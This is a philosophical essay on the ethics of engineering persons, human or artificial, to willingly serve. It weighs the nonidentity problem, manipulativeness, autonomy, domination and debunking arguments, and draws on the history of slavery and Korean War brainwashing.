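In ordinary usage, we harm someone if we leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. By this standard, the people who altered the adult harmed her if she would otherwise have had a better life. The conditioned child may have the same complaint, although nobody can say exactly what she would have become.

But suppose the altered adult had been a lonely, anxious lawyer, and the operation improved her life. Most people would still be outraged. So harm is not the whole explanation, even when we can easily compare someone's life before and after the change.

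The designed person has no other life to compare with hers, which is the source of the nonidentity problem. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Harming Future Persons*, Schwartz (1978) and Adams (1979) first raised this problem, and Parfit later made it famous. In between, Gregory Kavka stressed in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) how easily small differences in the conditions of conception change who will exist. A couple who wait a few months to conceive will have a different child, because the egg and sperm will be different. Parfit asked how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

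Applied to the designed person, the problem is an argument that her makers did nothing wrong:

1. If they had chosen differently, she would never have existed.
2. Her life is worth living, so making her was not bad for her.
3. Making her was not bad for anyone else.
4. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone.
5. So making her was not wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the idea behind the fourth premise the person-affecting intuition. This intuition seems obvious in everyday life, where wrongs usually have victims.

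Whether the first premise is true depends on how the makers worked. It is true if they picked her embryo from several or wrote her DNA from scratch. If they took an embryo that was going to become a philosopher and edited a gene that affected her tastes, we might well think she would have existed either way. Her case would then resemble the conditioned child's. Petersen warns that a critic who relies on this may have to accept a duty to enhance embryos, since a person whose makers could have improved her life but didn't also misses out. A critic might reply that making someone's life worse is more serious than failing to make it better.

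### Replacing a philosopher or adding a launderer

An invented example helps separate two choices that people easily confuse. Suppose ten people each have a life worth 70, on a scale where anything above zero is worth living. A laboratory can make a philosopher whose life would be worth 80, a launderer whose life would be worth 50, or both. Neither would affect the existing ten.

| Whom the laboratory makes | Total welfare | Average welfare |
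|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 700 | 70.0 |
| The launderer | 750 | 68.2 |
| The philosopher | 780 | 70.9 |
| Both | 830 | 69.2 |

Creating the launderer instead of the philosopher lowers total well-being by 30, but no one is worse off. The philosopher never exists, and the launderer would not have existed otherwise. Petersen says we might still condemn the choice if we think an act can be wrong merely because it produces less well-being than an alternative.

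Adding the launderer to the world raises the total by 50, whether or not the laboratory also makes the philosopher. Petersen thinks adding her is permissible. He argues that if it were wrong to add a worthwhile life because better ones were possible, we ought to prevent the births of wild animals, and only people who could give their children the very best lives should be parents. Human beings would also have to stop reproducing once a machine could produce people capable of greater pleasures than ours.

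So Petersen condemns at most the replacement, and he is unsure even about that. If the laboratory must make the philosopher at 80 rather than the launderer at 50, it must presumably make an enhanced philosopher at 95 as soon as it can. He thinks this conclusion is neither obviously right nor obviously wrong.

Petersen's distinction doesn't settle which alternatives count. A laundry company would prefer to describe itself as adding a launderer, and could say that it would never have paid for a philosopher, so the alternative was nobody. But if a philosopher would have cost the same, not wanting to make one seems a poor excuse. Bales remarks that anyone able to create artificial servants could plausibly create artificial non-servants instead, and the same is true in the human case. However, if the company may not make the launderer when it could make the philosopher, but may always make nobody,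 then it can avoid blame by choosing the outcome with the lowest total welfare.

Someone who cares about average welfare can object to adding the launderer, since she lowers the average from 70 to 68.2. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this standard would forbid a couple to have a very happy child if everyone else was even happier. It would also favor adding people in agony to a world where everyone was already in slightly worse agony.

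### The route to the repugnant conclusion

Petersen concedes that allowing a "fool satisfied" to be added is the most controversial step towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a world contains ten people with lives worth 80 each, and someone adds ten launderers with lives worth 50 each. Nobody loses anything, and the total rises from 800 to 1,300. A world in which all twenty have lives worth 66 seems better still, because it has a slightly higher total, 1,320, and no inequality. If adding the launderers did not make things worse, and levelling made them better, it seems to follow that twenty people at 66 are no worse than the original ten at 80.

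We can repeat these steps. If we add twenty people at 40 and then compare the result with forty people at 54, the total rises from 2,120 to 2,160. After enough rounds, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If each addition counts as an improvement, that population is better than the one we started with. Parfit stated this conclusion for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, and he found it hard to accept.

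One way to stop this at the start is to say that a new life improves the world only if its level of wellbeing is above some critical level. If that level is 60, a launderer at 50 makes the world worse by 10, which is the result a critic of engineered willingness wants. But ten launderers then count as a loss of 100, while one person in misery, at minus 20, counts as a loss of 80. On this theory, it would therefore be better to create the miserable person than the ten launderers, who would be glad to be alive. Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

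Petersen also considers the view that outcomes should be compared only by how they affect people who exist in both. On this view, the launderer's own welfare doesn't count, because she exists in only one outcome, and making her can be wrong only if it disappoints someone else, such as parents who had hoped for a different child. If a company grew its workers in bottles, there would be no parents to disappoint.

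These difficulties arise equally for an ordinary baby whose life will be worth 50, and some philosophers think that almost every credible theory leads to some version of the repugnant conclusion. On Petersen's argument, then, the designed person is in the same position as other people of middling welfare, and we have no special reason to object to making her. But the argument depends on the assumption that we need to consider only welfare.

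### Kavka's slave child

Kavka's best-known example challenges that assumption. A wealthy man pays a couple $50,000 under a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. As Bales notes, Kavka stipulated that the couple were not otherwise planning to have children. Kavka thought their conduct outrageous. In *The Ethics of Procreation*, the philosopher Jean Kazez (2010) retells the story with a couple who want to buy a yacht, and adds that the child does not wish he had never been born.

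Because there would have been no other child, the couple are adding a life rather than replacing a better one. Suppose the slave's life is worth 10. The total then rises by 10, the couple get their yacht, and nobody is worse off. If we still condemn them, we must reject the idea that adding a worthwhile life is always permissible when it makes nobody else worse off. This does not commit us to Petersen's absurd consequences, because someone can object to adding the slave child without objecting to adding dolphins.

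Petersen acknowledges that the same reasoning would excuse the miller's daughter for promising her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin, since without the promise she would not have married the king and had that child. He calls this result "surely counterintuitive".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Boonin does not think choices of this kind are wrong. Low welfare usually indicates that somebody has made a person worse off, and he thinks we react the same way in the rare cases where nobody has. But many people who understand the distinction still think the couple acted wrongly. David Heyd denies that we can compare a person's existence with her never existing, and concludes that creating someone is neither wrong nor permissible.

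Schwitzgebel and Garza offered a more extreme case in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). Ana and Vijay have a son, who is happy for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying to raise him. They cannot easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They argue that he has nothing to resent, because he had eight good years and they would never have had him if they had known they would be supporting him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that people who decide to have a child take on a responsibility for him, and that giving him life does not entitle them to take it away.

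Here, though, the son is plainly worse off than if his parents had let him live. The case shows that a laundry company would be wrong to cut off the designed person's food and tell her to be grateful for the years she had enjoyed, but not that it was wrong to make her.

### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Bales rejects the person-affecting principle with an example that doesn't involve creating people. While his wife is in the restroom, a husband changes her restaurant order because he thinks she should have chosen something healthier. This may leave neither her nor anyone else worse off, but he should not have done it. James Woodward uses an example from Adams in which a ticket agent refuses to sell a man a seat because of the man's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The agent has accidentally saved the man's life but has still wronged him.

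These examples show that the fourth premise of the nonidentity argument is false as it stands. They also explain why the operation on the lonely lawyer was wrong even if it improved her life, since someone overrode her choice too. They fit the designed person less well. The wife had ordered her dinner and the passenger had asked for a ticket, but the designed person had asked for nothing when her makers chose her genes, so we still need to know what they owed her.

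Bales takes an answer from Doran Smolkin (1999), who holds, roughly, that we wrong someone by creating her if we give her a life that lacks one of the central goods needed for flourishing. Smolkin counts autonomy among these goods, so the couple wrong the slave child even if they do not harm him. Bales argues that creating willing artificial servants would be a serious wrong for the same reason. The argument applies to the designed person only if she also lacks autonomy, which anyone who believes she is as free as her neighbours will deny.

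Parfit raised a different doubt about rights of this kind. If the servant is glad to be alive and could not have existed on better terms, perhaps we can treat her as having waived her right, as we do with an unconscious patient who urgently needs surgery. David Velleman replies that being glad to have been born does not waive a birthright. And if her makers designed her to be glad, her gladness is no better evidence that she waived her right than the altered adult's approval is evidence of consent.

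Matthew Rendall, drawing on Kavka, argues that children should have lives worth living, a certain minimum of well-being where possible, and a fair share of benefits and burdens. He holds that taking more than our share is wrong even if they would willingly give up their rights. A company that paid the designed person almost nothing because she would happily work for free would violate the fair-share principle. A company that paid her properly might satisfy all three.

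A right against being created in bad conditions may also imply that blameless people did wrong. Kazez insists that an explanation of what Kavka's couple did wrong should not condemn enslaved Americans who had children before abolition. She suggests that the couple knowingly cause many miserable and degrading moments, which a slight surplus of good ones does not justify. She compares them to a mother who skips her medicine and is by turns wonderful and horrible to her children, leaving them with barely more fun than misery. She admits that this account may be hard on the enslaved parents. Bales addresses their case by saying that people have a strong right to have and raise children, and that creating a child in bad conditions may be wrong only if the parents are responsible for the good the child lacks, whereas here the slaveholders are responsible.

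Seana Shiffrin (1999) argued that a person can suffer harm without being worse off overall. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a present and it hits you on the head, he has harmed you, even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. She thought we may injure someone without her consent to save her from something worse, but not merely to give her a bonus. In her view, existence is like the gold, since no one suffers from not being created and every life brings injuries.

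This is a serious challenge to having children at all, but it doesn't single out the designed person. Shiffrin understood harm largely as a conflict between a person's will and her experience or circumstances. The designed person's makers removed much of that conflict in advance, so by this measure an ordinary child who will spend forty years in a job she hates has the stronger complaint. Elizabeth Harman's account, which bases harm on bad states such as pain, disease and disability, gives a similar result. So does Bonnie Steinbock's decent minimum, which depends on whether a child can expect goods such as pleasure, learning and relationships with other people.

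### If the slave child were willing

As Kazez tells it, Kavka's slave child would have a much better life if he were free. The child suffers, belongs to another man and cannot leave, and Kavka did not say that he wanted to be a slave. The designed person enjoys her work, belongs to nobody and may leave whenever she likes, so outrage on the child's behalf does not automatically extend to her.

Suppose first that the couple choose an embryo that will grow into someone who loves serving, but keep the rest of the contract. Most people would still condemn them. The child may be happy, but his happiness depends on how his owner treats him. His owner can beat him, sell him or send him away from his friends, and he has no legal protection.

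Now suppose there is no owner. The couple choose the same embryo, raise the child kindly with full legal rights, and let him look for work as a servant when he grows up. Much of the outrage disappears, although some people will still be uneasy. Much of our reaction to the original case seems to have been to slavery itself, with its suffering and insecurity.

Bales considers the objection that arguing from the slave child to willing servants is circular because the two cases are so alike. He answers that human slavery is more familiar and that people have thought about it for a long time. That is true, but they have mostly thought about the enslavement of people who wanted to be free, so their conclusions are a less reliable guide to someone who wants to serve and has nothing to escape from.

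In the final version, the wealthy man again pays the couple $50,000 to choose that embryo, because he hopes to hire the grown child, who will still be free to refuse. Many people will find this more objectionable than the version without a payment. The child's life is just as good in both, so his welfare cannot be the reason.

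## What the makers do wrong even if nobody is harmed

If the wealthy man acts worse than a couple who choose the same embryo without being paid, the reason must lie in what he did or why he did it, and the payment alone doesn't explain it. Petersen compares commissioning a servant to paying an obstetrician, who helps bring a child into the world without giving anyone a claim to own it. But the man pays the couple to choose what the child will want as an adult, which an obstetrician doesn't do.

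Several philosophers have tried to say what is wrong with choosing another person's desires for your own benefit. They object to the makers' conduct, so they can condemn the designed person's makers without finding fault with her natural twin, whom nobody made for a purpose.

### Using her as a mere means

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. This still allows us to use people. A customer uses a shopkeeper to get bread, but he also respects her ends, because he pays her and she can refuse to serve him.

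Petersen presents Kantians with a dilemma. If a person designed to want to do laundry is capable of autonomy, then clean laundry is one of her own ends, and it would be wrong to keep her from it. If she isn't, we can no more wrong her by giving her our shirts than we can wrong a washing machine. He concludes that we may let her do the laundry in either case. He adds that it is permissible to want to do laundry, whereas it would be wrong to design people who wanted to kill.

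The dilemma concerns what we may let her do once she exists, and a Kantian who objects to her design can accept all of it. As Carl Shulman remarks of sheepdogs, in an interview that rgb quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum, the objection has to be to breeding a dog that needs to herd, not to letting it herd. The Kantian argument against the laundry company would then be:

1. It is wrong to treat a person merely as a means.
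2. The company chose the designed person's ends only because they would make her useful to it.
3. Choosing someone's ends only because they will make her useful to you is treating her merely as a means.
4. So the company acted wrongly.

Petersen's comparison with the shopkeeper doesn't answer this. The shopkeeper wanted to make a living before the customer walked in, so he had to offer her something she already wanted. The company didn't need to persuade the designed person, because it had decided in advance what that person would want.

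The second premise is easier to attack. People have often had children to work on the farm or look after them in old age, and some couples conceive a child partly so that its umbilical cord blood can save a sick sibling. Few of us think these parents wrong a child they also love. The company's directors might likewise insist that they cared about the designed person's happiness as well as profit. We could test this by asking what they would do if she decided at thirty to become an architect. They have some claim to have treated her as an end if they would gladly help her train, but not if they would complain about the wasted investment.

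An essay in Epoché Magazine (2024) argues that making an artificial person as a mere means exploits that person, and that a virtuous person exploits nobody. The essay also considers the utilitarian reply that making artificial servants might be right, or even a duty, if it produced enough benefit. Kantians will reject that reply, but exploitation is harder to prove against a company that pays its laundress well and never takes unfair advantage of her.

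### Giving a person a purpose at all

Pruss (2026) argues in *We should not make human-like AI* that good motives would not excuse the makers. His reasoning is that we make artefacts to serve our purposes, so if we make a person, we treat that person as a mere means. He thinks this is true even if our only purpose is for the person to live a free life, because that is still our purpose and we have no right to impose one. Bales similarly worries that beings designed to do good in general would be "mere hammers in the hands of morality".

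Pruss is writing about digital persons, and his argument condemns too much if we apply it to human beings. A couple at a fertility clinic may hope their daughter will live freely and well, which is also a purpose they have for her. One could reply that the couple are having a child rather than making a product, though that difference shrinks with every feature the clinic lets them choose. It is also hard to see their hope as an imposition, because their daughter would fulfil it by doing whatever she freely decided, even if she ignored her parents.

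Another of Pruss's arguments fits the laundress better. Whoever designs a person decides her basic purposes in life, and Pruss thinks we have no right to control someone else in that way. The natural twin has the same basic purpose, but she got it by chance, so nobody controlled her. However, neither woman chose what she would care about most, so a critic still has to explain why it is worse for a company to decide this than to leave it to chance.

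### A manipulative character

In 2019 Chomanski argued that the makers of artificial servants would show a vice, which he called manipulativeness, even if the servants were fully autonomous and making them benefited everyone. He took the idea from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who described the vice in Aristotle's manner, as getting wrong what a virtuous person gets right: how much to steer other people, by what means and towards what ends. A manipulative person is too ready to think it is his place to arrange things so that others act as he wants.

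Applied to the designed person, Chomanski's argument is roughly this:

1. Her makers give her such a strong desire to serve that she is very unlikely to choose another life, even though she can reflect on the desire.
2. They thereby treat the choice of her career as theirs to make, and ignore her own ability to reason about it.
3. Anyone who does this is too ready to steer another person's choices, and so is manipulative.
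4. It is wrong to act in a way that expresses this vice.
5. So it was wrong to make her.

Petersen had already argued that calling the design of servants vicious explains nothing unless we also know why it is vicious. Chomanski does better because he names manipulativeness, a vice we already recognise in ordinary life. We would think a mother manipulative if she disliked her son's girlfriend and secretly arranged a job abroad for her. The designed person had no reasoning to bypass when her makers acted, but Chomanski only needs to show that her makers were manipulative, not that anyone manipulated her. Someone who posts a forged letter shows a manipulative character even if the letter never arrives.

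Chomanski also considers a case where the makers' methods are less reliable, and only 80 out of 100 servants would choose a life of service. He thinks making them would still be manipulative, but he doubts there is a clear threshold and admits that any figure he gave, such as 60 or 51, might be arbitrary.

He may not need a threshold. No exact sum of money separates a thrifty person from a miser, and Baron's account covers means and ends as well as amounts. Two musicians who fill their house with instruments may make their daughter far more likely to become a musician, but she can refuse to practise, and they would probably be content if she preferred chemistry. If a company made her more likely, by the same amount, to iron its customers' shirts, it would be steering her for its own profit by a method she could not resist.

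Suppose one of the 20 servants who choose something else becomes an architect and never thinks about ironing. Her makers were just as manipulative towards her as towards the 80 who serve, but she seems to have very little to complain about. The makers' bad attitude is therefore a better explanation of why we blame them than of what they did to the servant. Coercion is different, because a victim who gives in to a threat has a much greater complaint than someone who laughs at it.

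Musiał has since argued that the charge of manipulativeness applies far more widely than Chomanski supposed. Chomanski had described artificial workers whom companies could make for profit. Nobody would own them, they would have a life outside work, and they could resign. Their first employer would pay their makers a fee, as a football club does for a player whom another club has trained. Musiał thinks that even these makers would be manipulative, though less so, because they would still be choosing a worker's desires without being able to reason with her. To avoid manipulativeness entirely, makers would have to give her no innate desires or leave the choice to a random process that could produce even someone who enjoyed hurting people.

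Musiał doesn't conclude that makers should do this, since he thinks manipulativeness is sometimes justified. But if he is right, a couple who chose an embryo without a strong tendency to violence would be showing a vice, though an excusable one. It seems more natural to say that they steered their child by about the right amount. Without Baron's word "too", the laundry company looks no worse in kind than the couple.

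### Who is the author of her life

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that parents should not choose their children's genes to enhance them. As Herissone-Kelly (2012) explains, his central claim seems to be that enhancement would reduce the child's autonomy and leave her unable to take part as an equal in a community of moral agents. Habermas made an exception for preventing severe disease, because we can assume the child would agree to it. But the makers of a willing servant can also assume she would agree, since they are deciding what she will like. To keep them from using this exception, Habermas would have to disregard any agreement that the intervention itself produced.

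In *The Ethics of Designing People*, Danaher (2019) describes how Musiał applied these ideas to artificial servants. Musiał thought a designed person cannot fully be the author of her own life, because she has to live with expectations that someone else built into her. Parents have expectations too, but Musiał answered that a child usually meets these after she has learned to talk, so she can argue with her parents or come to share their hopes for reasons of her own. It is much harder for a designed person to challenge expectations built into her genes.

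This answer is less helpful about the conditioned child, whose makers influenced her through her upbringing but started before she could talk. Ordinary parents also start then, and by the time a child can argue, they have given her a language and much of her sense of what is normal. If the chance to answer back is what matters, we should object to any influence that a child can never question later, whether it comes from her genes or her upbringing.

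Danaher mentions that he is shorter than he would like to be, presumably because of his parents' genes, and doesn't hold it against them. Musiał would say that this differs from parents choosing their child's height, because nobody intended Danaher to be short. Danaher is not convinced, because evolution and culture shape the desires of people nobody designed, and he thinks those desires are no more their own just because they can't be traced to one person. In his view, an undesigned person who thinks she is the author of herself is under an illusion, and she might even find it more reassuring to learn that somebody had meant her to be as she is.

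The rest of Musiał's case concerns equality. The designed person knows that she exists because someone wanted a servant, and she can never have the same role in her designer's existence. She also differs from everyone who wasn't designed. Belief in a creator god doesn't have this effect, because God would have designed everyone and nobody would be singled out for service.

These facts could make her feel inferior, or lead others to treat her as if she were, but they don't make her inferior. A child whose parents wanted him only to inherit a throne or a farm has the same moral standing as anyone else. If people look down on the designed person because of her origin, they are making a mistake, and the makers are partly to blame if they could have predicted it.

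Musiał's strongest claim, which Bales rejects, is that choosing any of an artificial person's desires in advance impairs its autonomy. Musiał even suggested that the only ethical way to make such a person might be to specify none of its features.

Danaher also thinks this goes too far. He sees nothing wrong with designing someone to be more imaginative and better at learning, because she could use these abilities for whatever she decided to do. But he admits that it may be wrong to design a person who really wants to do your ironing, at least if she would find the desire hard to give up. He thinks people who could design her could probably also reprogram her later, so she could get rid of the desire if she wanted to. But she would have to want to stop ironing before she asked to be reprogrammed, and her makers chose her genes so that she wouldn't want to stop.

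### The right to an open future

Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) supports an objection that does not depend on whether anyone is the author of herself. Feinberg argued that some of a child's rights can be violated before she is able to use them. A baby cannot yet walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so when she was older. He thought adults should hold such rights in trust until the child can make her own decisions. In 1972, the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Such cases troubled Feinberg because a child educated only for life on an Amish farm might have little chance of any other.

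The people who raised the conditioned child violated this right if they closed off ambitions she would otherwise have had. The designed person's case is less clear, because a more open future was never available to her and her makers have not removed any of her options. She can study law, and they have only made sure that she would rather not. Feinberg's supporters can reply that a trustee who handed over the whole estate would still be cheating if he had first made certain that the heir would never want to spend it.

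Every upbringing closes off some futures. A girl who practises the violin for ten years will probably never be an Olympic gymnast. Feinberg thought parents could avoid imposing a life on a child by following her own inclinations as they appeared, since even a small child helps to shape the person she becomes. That is sensible advice for most parents, but it would not protect the designed person, because kind foster parents who encouraged whatever she seemed to love would be encouraging the desire to serve that her makers gave her.

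### Masters who never interfere

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit considered a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but Pettit thought he was still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave depended on the master's goodwill. Pettit called this domination. People dominate you if they can interfere in your choices arbitrarily, without having to take your interests or opinions into account.

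This shows how a relationship can be seriously wrong even if nobody suffers in it. It explains why we still object to the sale of Kavka's slave child even if the child is willing and his owner is kind. But nobody owns the designed person, and nobody could stop her if she decided to leave.

Isaiah Berlin recognized that a tyrant doesn't free his subjects by conditioning them not to want what he refuses them. He concluded that freedom depends on which options are open to us, whether or not we want to take them. Pettit agreed in a 2011 article, but added that nobody must have the power to remove those options at will.

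On this view, the designed person's contentment makes her neither free nor unfree. If nothing and nobody would stop her from leaving, she is as free to become an architect as someone who hates travelling is free to go to Peru. Pettit's argument therefore applies to far fewer cases than it first seems to. It does apply to the conditioned child if she depends on drugs to stay contented and the people who raised her control the supply, since they could change what she wants at any time. It would also apply to a company that could adjust the designed person's desires after she was born.

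Even if her customers dominate her, that can't be what was wrong with making her, because they have exactly the same power over her natural twin. Their power is still alarming, since she will do almost anything they ask, and a decent society would try to protect her from the worse ones. We could also say that the makers dominated her when they chose her genes with no one to check them. Like Raz's similar remark about subjecting one person's will to another's, this has the weakness here that she did not yet exist.

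### How people would treat other workers

Even if the makers don't wrong the servant, they may be wronging other people. Kant thought a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does the dog no injustice, but damages his own humanity and becomes harder in his dealings with people. Perhaps people who get used to willing servants will treat unwilling ones worse.

Petersen replies that shooting a dog is cruel, but letting a dog fetch a stick is more like doing it a favour, and so is letting a launderer do laundry. He also thinks we would be unlikely to confuse robots with human workers, since a robot designed for laundry might look like a large bin. He concedes that the worry is more serious for engineered human beings. They would look like everybody else, so we might come to expect the same servility from people who had never agreed to it, an inference he calls bad induction.

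People used to engineered servants might come to expect the same willingness from everyone else, though no one can test this until such servants exist. A man whose laundress has always been delighted to work on Sundays may be annoyed when a waitress wants the day off, even if he isn't cruel to either of them. The World State in *Brave New World* keeps people from confusing the castes by dressing each in its own colour, with khaki for the Deltas, but most people would think that made things worse.

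Willing servants might also weaken other workers' bargaining position. Chomanski notes that employers often have to pay more for dangerous work because people are reluctant to do it, and servants who felt no reluctance could do it for less. He compares their arrival to immigration, and thinks it at least possible that society as a whole would benefit. The woman who used to earn a living by ironing may take little comfort from that, but she would have lost the same job to cheap washing machines, and hardly anyone thinks it was wrong to invent them.

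### Voters who hand back their votes

Shulman doesn't think consent and legal rights are enough to protect the minds people create. In the interview rgb quotes, he imagines giving an artificial mind the vote and a right to its own money. If its makers have programmed it to send them every dollar and vote as they prefer, he says, these rights are "just empty shells". The rights also let the makers reshape society as they like.

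The same could happen with human beings. Suppose 5,200 of a town's 10,000 voters want to tax the laundry company and the other 4,800 don't. The company has raised 500 designed women who want whatever it wants, and they now reach voting age. They vote against the tax, which fails by 5,300 votes to 5,200. If each woman earns $30,000 a year, lives on $20,000 and gratefully returns the rest, the company also gets back $5 million a year in wages.

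The usual safeguards against coercion wouldn't help the designed women. A secret ballot protects a threatened servant because her employer can't find out how she voted, but the designed women would vote for the company even in secret. A minimum wage and a right to strike wouldn't help them either, because these protections depend on the worker wanting something her employer doesn't.

The designed women vote for the company's policies because its directors support them, not because the women themselves think the policies wise. If the directors changed sides the night before the election, all 500 women would too, so the company would in effect have 500 extra votes. One objection is that parents and churches also raise children who tend to vote as they do. But a farmer's daughter who shares her father's politics usually believes that his party would govern better, and she may change her mind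 if it governs badly.

The other townspeople could complain about this even if none of the women did. They would object mainly to the women's deference, since a woman designed to love laundry for its own sake might think carefully about taxes and vote against the company. Their complaint also depends on numbers, because one natural twin who voted as her employer wished would hardly ever affect a result. If 500 such twins happened to work for the same company, they would distort the election just as badly, but no one would have planned it.

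Once the women exist, the town has no good way to deal with them. If they keep the vote, the company controls the result of any close election. If the town takes it away, it completes what the company started by turning 500 adults who have broken no law into a caste without political rights.

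## Whether the feeling depends on familiar human nature

The townspeople who lose their tax vote to 500 designed women have a definite complaint. But most people who hear about a single happy laundress object to her makers before they have thought of any complaint, and many still object after noticing gaps in the reasons they then give. There may be a good reason for their objection that nobody has yet stated well, or the feeling may come from something that has little to do with whether the makers acted wrongly. Explanations of the second kind are called debunking because, if true, they give us reason to trust the moral belief less.

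### How a debunking argument works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces arguments of this kind to a simple form:

1. Some cause explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That cause is "off track", meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth about such claims.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

Someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin is an obvious example. So is a doting mother who would think her son's actions admirable whatever he did. Korman's *Debunking arguments* lists many other subjects on which philosophers argue this way, including colour, mathematics and religion.

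Every belief has some causes that are irrelevant to its truth, so the first premise has to require more than the presence of such an off-track cause. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the speculation is right, the disease might only have drawn his attention to something he then found good reasons to believe. An off-track cause discredits a belief only if it rules out good reasons having played a part.

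A successful debunking argument also shows only that a belief is unjustified. The belief may still be true, and a similar argument may discredit the opposite belief. Usually we do better to examine a person's reasons for a belief than its origin. But Kahane points out that in ethics, people eventually run out of reasons and rely on intuition, and that the origin of a belief matters most at that point. Unease about the laundress is often an intuition of this kind.

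The best-known recent evolutionary debunking argument is Street's (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Street observes that people almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to look after their children and to repay those who help them. Creatures who thought the opposite would have been less likely to survive and raise offspring, so natural selection explains these judgements whether or not they are true. Street argues that if moral truths exist independently of what anyone values, evolution could have led us to them only by luck, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat.

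Street argues that we can't count on careful thinking to correct for evolution's influence on our values, because when we reflect on one value we have to rely on others, and evolution influenced those too. She thinks we should give up the idea that moral truths are independent of our attitudes, but she doesn't conclude that all our values are mistaken.

### Imagining misery that isn't there

The simplest debunking explanation of the feeling about willing servants relies on our experience of other people, without appealing to evolution. Nearly everyone we have met dislikes being controlled, so when we hear that a woman wants nothing more than to wash other people's clothes, we suspect that she is frightened or has given up hoping for anything better. Petersen warns against assuming that a designed person must be discontented "deep down" because we would be. He also thinks we struggle to imagine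 someone wanting such work without having been coerced, which would explain why people confuse a designed person with a victim of brainwashing.

Put in Kahane's form, the familiarity explanation is:

1. People condemn the designed person's makers because they picture her as secretly unhappy, or as someone whose earlier wishes the makers overrode.
2. She is happy and had no earlier wishes, so what people picture tells them nothing about her case.
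3. So their condemnation is not good evidence that making her was wrong.

Suspecting hidden misery is much more reliable than chance, and it may be an excellent habit that goes wrong only in an imaginary case. We can judge the habit by looking at what happened when people said that others were content to serve.

### Contented slaves

Defenders of American slavery often claimed that slaves were happy. In *Cannibals All!* (1857), the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh called the slaves of the South "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". A year later, Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina told the Senate that the slaves were "happy, content, unaspiring".

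In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright tried to explain why slaves ran away if they were as happy as slavery's defenders claimed. He proposed that runaways had a disease he called drapetomania, from the Greek words for a runaway and madness. He thought that masters caused it by treating slaves as equals or by treating them cruelly, and that they could prevent it by keeping slaves well fed and submissive. He recommended whipping slaves who became sulky without cause. Cartwright assumed that black people were servile by nature, and because he attributed escapes to disease, no number of them could have changed his mind.

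Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, explained in his *Narrative* (1845) why slaves said they were content. Colonel Lloyd owned so many people that he didn't know them all by sight. One of them met him on the road without recognizing him and, when Lloyd asked, admitted that his master treated him badly. A few weeks later Lloyd had the man chained and sold to a Georgia slave trader. Other slaves learned to tell anyone who asked that their masters were kind. Douglass was also astonished to meet northerners who took the slaves' singing as a sign of happiness, because in his experience they sang most when they were most unhappy.

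When his conditions improved, Douglass wanted his freedom more. He concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". Hugh Auld, one of his masters, seems to have agreed. He stopped his wife from teaching Douglass to read, saying that learning would make him unfit to be a slave. The nurses in *Brave New World* give infants electric shocks to put them off books for much the same reason.

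The Civil War tested the slaveholders' claims. Roughly half a million people risked their lives to flee to the Union lines. Many others stayed. People with small children and no money had few places to go, though some former owners took staying as proof of loyalty. In the 1930s, some elderly former slaves told government interviewers that they had eaten better under slavery. Most of the interviewers were white, and many of the people they spoke to were hungry.

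This history gives good reason to distrust reports of willing servitude. It also complicates Petersen's argument that gut reactions have a poor record. He says they are least reliable about people who differ from "us" in, for example, skin colour, religion or sexual orientation, and suggests that unease about willing servants may be another such prejudice. But slaveholders erred by supposing that other people were different by nature and didn't mind what they themselves would have hated. Someone who suspects that the laundress is secretly unhappy makes the opposite mistake of assuming that she is like them.

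We can learn less from the history of slavery about what a designed person would be like. Douglass was describing people with ordinary human desires, whom others held by violence. If he was right that nobody can be both thoughtful and content in slavery, it was partly because anyone who thought about it could see what they were missing and wanted it. The designed person can also see what she is missing, but she doesn't want it.

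### Prisoners in Korea

The treatment of American prisoners in the Korean War is a better example of a deliberate attempt to change what people want. Their Chinese captors made them attend political lectures, discuss the lessons in groups and write confessions, and rewarded those who cooperated. The journalist Edward Hunter had popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950, and by the end of the war many Americans believed the communists had found a way to replace people's convictions.

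The Korean War armistice of 1953 let prisoners choose whether to go home. The United States counted 7,140 Americans as captured, of whom about 2,700 had died. About 4,400 returned and 21 refused, or about one survivor in 210. Two others refused at first but changed their minds during the waiting period, and the army court-martialled both. Most of the 21 eventually left China.

The captors may have converted even fewer men than this. Some of those who stayed had informed on other prisoners and had reason to fear a trial. Clarence Adams, one of three black soldiers who stayed, said he hoped to escape racial discrimination. More than 22,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners also refused to go home, but hardly anyone in America said they had been brainwashed. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning Americans, found that the captors had obtained a good deal of collaboration but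 changed few beliefs.

These results support the suspicion that willingness produced in an adult by other people will be shallow and will not outlast the pressure. They give us good reason to doubt that anyone could make the altered adult by such methods, but weaker reason to doubt that anyone could make the conditioned child, whose makers would have years and would start before she had any convictions. They hardly bear on the designed person. So the familiarity explanation has the most evidence in the case of the altered adult, where we need it least, because nearly everyone agrees that her makers wronged her even if the change is permanent.

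### Whether people accept what a story tells them

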